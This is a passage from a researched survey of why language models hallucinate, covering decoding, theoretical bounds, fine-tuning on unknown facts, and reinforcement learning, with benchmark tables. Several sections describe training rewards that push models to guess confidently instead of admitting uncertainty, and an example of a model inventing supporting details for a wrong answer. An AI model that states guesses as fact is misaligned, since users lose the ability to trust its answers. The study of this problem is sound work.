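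With greedy decoding, small models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones invented more. Within a single answer, a model usually gave correct items first, then invented ones, and finally repetitions. Raising the temperature of Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, reduced repetition but increased hallucination. The model also gave fewer correct items, probably because sampling skipped tokens that greedy decoding would have picked. Nucleus sampling had the same effects. Lee and colleagues also found that moving from greedy decoding to nucleus sampling nearly eliminated repetition but raised the share of wrong names from 40% to 52%.

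Less repetition in exchange for more false statements can be a bad trade for readers. Anyone can see that a list contains "blue" six times, but an invented name in a list of manga artists looks like all the others. Holtzman and colleagues recommended nucleus sampling because it produced better text, and the text was better in fluency and variety. A test that counts only repetition would miss the added false statements.

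Less looping does not always come with more fabrication. Roig's models also looped less at higher temperatures, but their fabrication rates did not consistently rise. The prompts may explain the difference, since a model asked for 25 items has to fill the list with something, whereas Roig's models could reply that the documents didn't contain the answer. However, when Ivgi and colleagues didn't fix the number of items, larger Pythia models still repeated less and invented more. Ivgi and colleagues tested open models released by 2024, including Llama 3, so the size of the effect in current chatbots is unknown.

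### The limits of changing only the decoding

Like a low temperature, a low *p* helps only when the right answer is already the most probable one. DoLa was meant to handle the other cases, but its gains mostly disappeared on newer models.

Lee and colleagues' results for a much larger model, with 530 billion parameters, allow a rough comparison between the effects of training and sampling. With ordinary nucleus sampling, 33.3% of the names the model generated were wrong. Further training on Wikipedia, with the article's title added to each sentence and more emphasis on predicting how sentences end, lowered this to 18.3%. Factual-nucleus sampling then lowered it to 14.5%. Training therefore reduced the error rate by 15 percentage points and factual-nucleus sampling by about 4, though the sampling method might have reduced it more if they had applied it first.

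Decoding methods can also correct an answer or avoid giving one. Some go back and replace an earlier token when confidence drops, which could remove a wrong name before the model builds on it. Huang points out that these methods should be compared with others at equal compute, because revising an answer gives them extra chances to be right.

Another method that Huang describes, Contrastive Decoding with Abstention, runs the model with three prompts: one that relies on memory, one that includes a document, and one with an instruction to abstain. It then blends the token scores, giving more weight to abstention when the model has little confidence in either source. This could help with obscure facts, where models tend to guess. It would not prevent confident wrong answers, because the weights depend on the model's confidence.

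## How training on text produces hallucination

Decoding rules work with the probabilities that training produced, so they don't explain why a false statement becomes probable. Errors in the training text are part of the explanation, since a model trained on many repetitions of a popular misconception tends to repeat it. But Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining can lead to hallucination even when every sentence in the text is true.

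Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained on limited data will write false sentences if it comes close to the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of text in general. The proof takes some work because it is easy to build a model that never errs, such as one that always outputs "I don't know" or one that only recites sentences from its error-free training text. Neither model meets the goal, because text in general includes true sentences that the training sample missed.

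### Generating and classifying

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares writing with a simpler task, labelling statements as valid or false. Half of the test statements come from real text, which the paper assumes to be free of errors. The other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can do this task, because it gives every statement a probability. A statement is labelled valid if its probability is above 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods.

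Theorem 1 of their 2026 paper (Corollary 1 in the 2025 preprint) links the two tasks:

- err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of test statements that the model labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and plausible falsehoods. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the combined share of the model's output taken up by statements above the threshold and their combined share of real text.

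Suppose real text mentions the birthdays of 100 people equally often, and a model has learned 80 of them. For each of the other 20 people, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 false ones, so the threshold is 1/36,400. The 80 learned birthdays each have a probability of 1%, well above the threshold. Every date for the other 20 people has a probability of 1/36,500, just below it, so the model wrongly labels 20 true birthdays as false. Those birthdays make up 20% of real text and therefore 10% of the test. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 10% − 0.3% − 0, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because it guesses for a fifth of the people and is wrong 364 times in 365.

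The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. A false statement above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E| in the model's output but a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generated errors as to the labelling errors. A calibrated model generates statements below the threshold about as often as true statements there occur in reality, which is 20% of the time in the example. But each true statement there has a probability of at most 1/|E| in the model's output, so together they can make up only a small part of that 20%, and the rest must be false.

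### Facts that appear only once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate the share of facts the model has never seen. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions in a sample are for people who appear only once, the next mention has about a 20% chance of being for someone new. Kalai and Vempala used this method to derive a lower bound on hallucination in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and later work extends the bound to prompts and abstentions. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of them.

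The exact bound, which holds with 99% probability, is:

- err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The singleton rate, sr, is the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. Min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for sampling error and can be large. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and about 19% for a billion.

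The proof in Kalai and colleagues' supplement relies on the training data containing no information about an unseen person's birthday, so one can imagine drawing the birthday at random after training. Whatever labels the model gives to that person's possible birthdays, it will be wrong half the time on average, and the factor of two turns this half into the whole unseen share. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises the answers it has seen and guesses evenly among the rest. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum for facts of this kind.

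Models still hallucinate when "I don't know" is added to their training text. A calibrated model learns how often people decline to answer, but it has to guess when it answers a question about a fact that was not in its training text.

The bound also leaves much hallucination unexplained. Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Book and article references also tend to appear many times, on publishers' sites and in CVs, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. OpenAI gives a clearer example of a poor fit between model and task. In ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". It processes the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than letter by letter.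 DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out as it reasons, correctly counted one.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

Calibration matters most. Suppose the model in the birthday example repeats only the 80 birthdays it has learned. All of its output is then above the threshold, compared with 80% of real text, so δ is 20 points and the minimum error rate drops below zero. Pretraining discourages this because cross-entropy loss heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to text that occurs. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss. Pretrained models are therefore likely to be well calibrated, though reinforcement learning can later undo this.

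In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how the share of facts seen only once affects hallucination by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows this slower rise because the models also became less calibrated.

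They then deliberately made models overconfident. They fine-tuned T5-Small, an older Google model, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of them ten times near the end of training. Calibration got worse, and hallucination fell by about 40% with little change in accuracy. But in two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by just 8% to 10%. Miscalibration can evidently reduce hallucination, but these results are too inconsistent to predict by how much.

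Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, appear to take the opposite view. They call confident hallucination a form of miscalibration and want developers to train for better calibration. The disagreement is mostly about what "calibration" means. A model that gives each of 365 dates the same small probability is calibrated in Kalai and colleagues' sense. But when it samples one date and states it without qualification, the answer sounds far more confident than the model's probabilities justify. Training could correct this mismatch by making the model express its doubt.

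The theorem also makes the less obvious assumption that falsehoods are picked at random. Suppose we add another 36,400 falsehoods to the birthday example, all so silly that the model would never write them. The threshold halves, so the model labels every date for the 20 unknown people as valid. The minimum error rate drops to 9.9%, even though 19.9% of the model's output is still false. The theorem remains true, but how informative it is depends on which falsehoods count as plausible.

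Kalai and Vempala's original framework also greatly simplifies facts. As Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation*, it counts a statement as a fact if it can occur in the source of the training text, and as a hallucination otherwise. It also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Real facts have more structure. For example, a model that has learned a person's birthday can rule out the other 364 dates. As *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains, the bound applies to arbitrary facts, which a model must have seen, and not to systematic ones, which follow from rules. A model that has learned to add can get a sum right without having seen it.

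Das and Srivastava also found that, within this framework, giving up calibration isn't enough to avoid hallucination. Any model that gives some probability to statements absent from its training data will almost certainly hallucinate. Because true statements are rare, most of that probability lands on falsehoods if the model spreads it widely, and if the model concentrates it on one statement, that statement is probably false. Only a model that repeats statements from its training data avoids the problem. They note that feedback on whether the model's output is true, which the framework doesn't include, could offer another way to avoid it.

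### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the much broader claim that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design or training. In their proof, they list all the models in some class and pair them with a list of questions. They define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. A similar construction makes each model fail on infinitely many questions.

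The proof relies on a very strict definition of hallucination. Each question has one correct output, and anything else counts as a hallucination, including "I don't know". OpenAI replies that a system with a database of answers and a calculator could give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and output "I don't know" for everything else. Such a system would be of little use, but it would never hallucinate in the usual sense. Xu and colleagues also construct their questions so that particular models get them wrong, so the proof doesn't show that models must make mistakes about birthdays or court cases.

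Even in theory, avoiding errors by abstaining can mean leaving answerable questions unanswered. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) measured this loss in an experiment described below, and *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examined the mathematical limits. In standard formal arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof, and some have neither. No program can always finish and answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. A program that always finishes and never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that can be proved or disproved. This limit does not apply to arithmetic with addition alone.

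So errors are unavoidable for a system that must answer every question, but not for one that may decline. Neither result can be used to estimate how often a real chatbot will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues' bound does give a rate, but only for calibrated models and arbitrary facts.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model did not know

Supervised fine-tuning, the stage after pretraining, uses example answers that can contain facts the model didn't learn in pretraining. Researchers had long suspected that training on such answers teaches a model to hallucinate. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, with questions such as "Where is Benedict located?"

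They first measured what the model knew by asking it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers each time. A fact was "highly known" if every greedy answer was right and "maybe known" if only some were. It was "weakly known" if only sampled answers were ever right, and "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong. About 36% of the facts were unknown.

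They then fine-tuned the model on sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving the unknown examples out of the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, when the model had memorised everything, including them clearly lowered accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of models fine-tuned on only one kind of fact.

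| Fine-tuning facts | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, stopped early | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes of fine-tuning on facts it did not know, the model gave wrong answers to almost half of the questions it had reliably answered before. Stopping training early avoided nearly all of this damage. Fine-tuning worked best with facts the model only sometimes got right, perhaps because it gave the model practice at recalling them.

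This looks like a dose-response relationship, with more training steps on the same data producing more errors about old facts. But the first two rows show that steps alone do little harm, since 50 passes over highly known facts cost only half a point. The dose is better measured by how many unknown facts the model has learned. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to accuracy after each pass:

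- accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned)

Both quantities are shares of the whole training set. With half the examples known and half unknown, learning all the known ones raises predicted accuracy to 40.6%, and then learning all the unknown ones lowers it to 36.4%. Measured accuracy also fell 4.2 points, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes. Errors also increased on kinds of question absent from the training set, though the effect was less than half as large.

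Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented most of the damage. With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Right answers fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. The results were almost the same after 50 passes. The study used only one model and short answers, so the exact trade-off may not hold elsewhere.

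### Why learning new facts damages old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in newer open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the smallest model, from the Qwen 2.5 family, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones, and stopped falling once it had learned them. Training on known facts alone did not cause this decline.

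They considered three explanations. The model might be learning to answer whether or not it has learned the answer, running out of room for facts, or storing new facts in a way that interferes with similar old ones. To distinguish between these, they trained the model on which countries invented places were in. Some names recombined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the city-like names reduced accuracy on old facts by 39 points, while the codes never reduced it by more than 4 points.

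Another test with 10,000 facts used names of intermediate similarity, made by replacing parts of the city-like names with random characters. The similarity scores measure how close the model's internal representations of the invented names were to those of real cities before fine-tuning.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
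| City-like, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference is a main cause. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the update also pushes its answers for similar names towards Greece, and enough of these updates can make it answer "Greece" instead of "Italy" for Milan. The results are strong evidence against a simple shortage of capacity, since a million codes did so little harm. They are less decisive against the habit explanation, because a model might learn to guess about things that look like codes without doing the same for real cities.

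Their remedy, self-distillation, limits how far the model's answers can drift. They trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a copy. They then trained it on all the facts, with a penalty for token probabilities that differed from the copy's. The drop in accuracy on old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. A penalty on changes to the model's parameters worked much less well. When the new facts don't matter, a simpler option is to update only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. With this method, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones.

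Both remedies also worked when models were trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Accuracy on old facts was 82.0% before training and 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 85.2% after self-distillation and 86.0% after attention-only training. Self-distillation produced slightly better answers to instructions than ordinary fine-tuning, while attention-only training produced slightly worse ones. Nobody has yet shown that these gains carry over to the far larger models behind commercial chatbots.

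### Wrong answers despite knowing the facts

Some errors occur even when the model has the relevant knowledge intact. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions that each describe a scientist and offer two similar candidates. A final detail rules out one of them. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it adds that the person did not formulate special relativity. A model that follows the strong association between relativity and Einstein would still pick Einstein.

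Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. The researchers also asked separately about the two facts needed for each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, got 23.9% of the main questions wrong, and in 61% of those cases it got both facts right when asked about them separately. More reasoning cut its error rate to 6.2% but barely helped GPT-5.2 and did not help Gemini.

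Hu, Tong and colleagues attribute such errors to associations that are frequent in the training text. They could not inspect that text, so this remains a hypothesis. A simple preference for famous names does not fit the results, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the errors almost disappeared, and six of the eight model configurations answered every question correctly.

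## How reinforcement learning for correct answers changes hallucination

Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have relied on reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Most of the training problems come from maths and programming, where a program can check the final answer. In the simplest scheme, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer.

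### Why abstention disappears

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how much the training update raises or lowers the probability of that answer's tokens.

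Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem, of which two are right, four are wrong and two are "I don't know". A right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each of the other six. The advantages of the six attempts add up to +1.15 and those of the two abstentions to −1.15, so the update favours attempting the problem even though most attempts failed. An abstention can never have a positive advantage, because its reward of 0 is never above the average. If all eight answers earn 0, every advantage is 0 and the update changes nothing.

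The incentive to guess doesn't depend on the method. The guessing threshold is zero, as on benchmarks that score only accuracy, so a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected reward. But during training, this pressure acts on the model at every update, as well as through a developer's choice between versions.

### The Hallucination Tax experiment

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this effect on four small open models. They trained each one on 40,007 maths competition problems, all with answers, and told it to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. They counted how often the models gave that reply to three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 maths word problems, 1,032 factual questions (such as where all aliens are located) and 246 altered competition problems.

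In one altered problem, somebody writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The original problem states that the integers start at 1, which makes the erased number 7. Without that condition, many answers fit. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers, worked out that they ran from 27 to 44, and answered 37. The arithmetic is correct, but nothing in the question supports the assumption.

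Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the 600 unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The other models' refusal rates also fell. Shi and colleagues report drops of more than 80% in some cases, which must be relative drops, because the models seldom refused even at the start.

They then replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions and repeated the training. For these, "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0. The table compares ordinary training with this mixed training. GSM8K is a set of answerable school maths problems.

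| Model | Refused, word problems | Refused, factual questions | Refused, altered competition problems | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% |

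Three of the four models learned to refuse, and the two instruction-tuned ones often did so within 50 training steps. The smallest model needed a training mix with 30% unanswerable problems to learn this. Larger shares reduced accuracy on answerable maths. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

Some of that loss may come from bad training items. The model o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and two of the researchers checked a sample and judged only 87% valid. If that rate holds throughout, training rewarded "I don't know" on about 520 of the roughly 4,000 altered problems in the 10% mix that had an answer or were defective in some other way. The 87% is itself uncertain, because Shi and colleagues report only moderate agreement between the two checkers.

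The 99% refusal rate on factual questions is also ambiguous, because all the answerable questions in the study were about maths, and a model that refused every factual question would score 100%. Shi and colleagues interpret the result as the model learning to reason about the limits of its knowledge, but the experiment can't distinguish this from the model learning to refuse anything that isn't a maths problem.

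The mixed reward gives a model no credit for admitting that it can't solve an answerable problem. Refusing has a higher expected reward than guessing only when the question is more likely to be unanswerable than the model is to get it right. If a problem has a 1% chance of being unanswerable and the model has a 5% chance of solving it, guessing is still the better choice. The training teaches models to recognise unanswerable questions, which is a different skill from recognising when they don't know a fact, such as somebody's birthday.

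### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six ordinary models with six reasoning models on TruthfulQA, a similar Chinese test called HalluQA, and a part of HaluEval in which the model must pick the correct one of two answers. They report that the reasoning models hallucinated far more on all three. The table shows the share of truthful or correct answers for three of the pairs, along with two OpenAI models they tested separately.

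| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53% → 45% | 71% → 52% | 59% → 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 37% → 7% | 38% → 12% | 32% → 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26% → 9% | 37% → 15% | 12% → 5% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59% → 62% | 63% → 70% | 53% → 56% |

Four of the six pairs, including those in the second and third rows, provide little evidence about reinforcement learning because their reasoning models are distilled. DeepSeek made these smaller models by supervised fine-tuning on text written by R1, without reinforcement learning for reasoning. The OpenAI models, which are not among the six pairs, show the opposite pattern, since o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests.

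The HaluEval scores also look odd. Random guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so lack of knowledge alone can't explain a score of 12%. The distilled models may have tended to choose the false answer, reached the output limit before answering, or failed to state a choice in a form the grader accepted. Li and Ng's list of error types includes incomplete output, though they found that faulty reasoning was the most common cause among 200 questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong.

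Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, grouped models by how their developers had trained them. They tested the models' accuracy on SimpleQA and on 17,944 questions from TriviaQA.

| Training | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
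| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Distillation only | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models trained with the full sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning became more accurate on both tests. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence generally reduces hallucination, while either stage alone tends to increase it. Distilled models did worse both in this study and in Li and Ng's. DeepSeek-R1 became less truthful in Li and Ng's tests but more accurate in Yao and colleagues'. Both results can be correct, because resisting a common misconception and recalling an obscure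 fact are different tasks.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of hallucination. R1 got 4.7 more right answers per hundred SimpleQA questions, but it may also have given more wrong ones if it declined less often, and Yao and colleagues don't report abstentions. Some of the lost accuracy also wasn't due to hallucination. DeepMath-Zero, whose only post-training was reinforcement learning, answered a question about the series *House of the Dragon* by repeating variants of a false quotation until it reached its length limit. A judge model found this kind of repetition in 18% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong SimpleQA answers, compared with 6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B.

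How far training moved a model's parameters did not predict how much factual accuracy it lost. GLM-4-Z1-32B's parameters moved almost 300 times as far from their starting values as DeepMath-Zero's, yet its TriviaQA accuracy rose by 2.7 points while DeepMath-Zero's fell by 20.1. Parameter distance therefore appears to be a poor proxy for the kind of optimisation pressure that affects factual accuracy.

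Neither comparison is a controlled experiment. Yao and colleagues point out that they compared released models rather than training their own, so data, number of updates and settings all differed. One of their four favourable cases, Qwen3-32B, compares a single model with reasoning switched off and on, so it tests the effect of reasoning, not training. Shi and colleagues provide better evidence about the reward itself because they trained the models and tested them before and after.

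### Three proposed causes and a stepwise reward

Li and Ng offer three mathematical reasons why a reward of 0 or 1 might cause hallucination. One is unstable updates. If a model has a probability *p* of answering correctly, a simple training method receives a signal only in that fraction of attempts. The size of the random variation relative to the average update is:

- √((1 − *p*) / *p*)

This is 1 for a problem that the model solves half the time and about 10 for one that it solves 1% of the time, so updates for the harder problem are mostly zero with occasional large jumps.

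They also argue that the model must keep its outputs varied to find rare right answers, and that this variety produces more false statements. Their third cause is that a model can get stuck giving the same wrong answer every time, because the reward is then always 0 and nothing in training pushes it towards a different answer.

The mathematics shows that learning from this reward can be difficult, but not that hallucination must increase. Getting stuck on a wrong answer explains why an old error persists, but not why new ones appear. None of the three causes involves abstention, although the explanation with the most direct experimental support is that models abstain less often.

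Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO) is meant to reduce hallucination by scoring the reasoning as well as the final answer. For questions with supporting Wikipedia passages, an entailment checker (HHEM-2.1) gives each sentence of the reasoning a score of 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the reward for the final answer, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For example, if two sentences are supported, one is neutral and one is contradicted, the average is 0.25, so the total reward is 1.25 with a right answer and 0.25 with a wrong one.

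FSPO then adjusts the advantage sentence by sentence. A contradicted sentence in a successful answer gets a negative advantage, and a supported sentence in a failed answer gets a positive one. The model can therefore learn even when it never reaches the right answer.

Li and Ng used FSPO to train three small models on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 maths problems. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B improved from 38% to 58% on TruthfulQA, from 48% to 83% on HaluEval and from 65% to 90% on GSM8K. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions might have produced some of those gains, so a fairer comparison is with the same model trained on the same data using ordinary GRPO. FSPO did better than GRPO on both HaluEval and competition maths. However, FSPO depends on the right passages and a reliable checker, and its final-answer reward is still the same for an abstention as for an error.

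### Longer reasoning

How long a reasoning model reasons may also affect how often it hallucinates. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied the reasoning length of 14 fully trained models on three sets of factual questions, without web search. They told most of the models to answer only if sure. Longer reasoning rarely improved accuracy by much, and it often increased wrong answers as a share of all questions. On SimpleQA, that share rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

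Most of these changes came from the models answering more or fewer questions. Of the new hallucinations that gpt-oss-20b produced with more reasoning, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer with less reasoning. Grok-3 mini hallucinated less with more reasoning, but in 93% of the cases where a wrong answer disappeared, it abstained instead of finding the right one. In one example, gpt-oss-20b started with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended up "fairly sure" of the same wrong year.

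Zhao and colleagues explain the flat accuracy with a result from information theory. Reasoning without outside sources can't add information about an arbitrary fact that the model never learned. If a question has *m* equally likely answers, and the model contains *I* nats of information about the right one, then:

- chance of failing to give the right answer ≥ 1 − (*I* + ln 2) / ln *m*

For an unknown birthday, *I* is 0 and *m* is 365, which gives a minimum failure rate of 88%. A guess actually fails 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose, but reasoning alone cannot get below it. Search helps because it brings in new information. On a set of hard research questions, more reasoning with a search tool raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut its wrong answers from 17% to 8%. Without search, more reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than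 10 points.

Newer results are less clear. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks answers against an artificial world whose facts the researchers control, found that reasoning had almost no effect on GPT-5.5, whose hallucination rate was 4.8% both without reasoning and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at maximum effort, mostly because its errors on questions about causes rose from 20% to 27%.

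In *PhantomBench* (2026), reasoning models hallucinated more than other models overall, though they abstained more when the question was whether something exists. But gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found. It also often hit the length limit at medium and high effort, which makes its rates harder to compare. Training and reasoning length are separate influences on hallucination, and comparing two finished models doesn't show whether a difference comes from training or reasoning length.

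### From PersonQA to recent system cards

Much of the concern about reasoning models began with the system card (a safety report published with a model) that OpenAI (2025) released for o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. It included PersonQA, a set of questions about public facts about people.

| Model | PersonQA, accuracy | PersonQA, hallucination rate | SimpleQA, accuracy | SimpleQA, hallucination rate |
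|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

The newer o3 had twice o1's hallucination rate on PersonQA but was also more accurate. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong. If both rates are shares of all questions, as their sums suggest, o1 left 37% of the questions unanswered and o3 only 8%. For every hundred questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. This fits the idea that o3 hallucinated more because it abstained less, but the card did not identify a cause. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because it is smaller.

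The pattern did not carry over to GPT-5. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* charts errors on real user prompts answered with web access.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

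The reasoning version of GPT-5 made about half as many errors as the main version and more correct claims per response, so it did not reduce errors just by writing less. In the older pair, the reasoning model o3 had nearly the same error rate as GPT-4o. These figures do not fit a general rule that reasoning models hallucinate more.

OpenAI's later figures depend heavily on the measure. According to *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relays press coverage, average hallucination rates fell from 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking to 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2. Aigazine, a news site, reports figures from the GPT-5.2 system card that put incorrect claims at 1.1%, 1.5% and 0.8% for the same three models. GPT-5.2 has the lowest rate in both sets, but GPT-5.1 improves on GPT-5 only in the first.

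Reports from 2026 mostly show further gains. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a site that tracks company claims, cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance. This relative figure could mean a fall from 10% to 4.75% or from 1% to 0.475%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 70.2% accuracy for the model on a revised version of SimpleQA. On a hard test in 12 languages, its share of wrong answers was 12.1%, the lowest of the models compared.

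These numbers can't be compared directly with the PersonQA results, because the questions, the graders and the access to search all changed. They do show that later reasoning models don't necessarily repeat o3's result, but not whether developers changed the reward, the data or something else.

### A narrower range of answers

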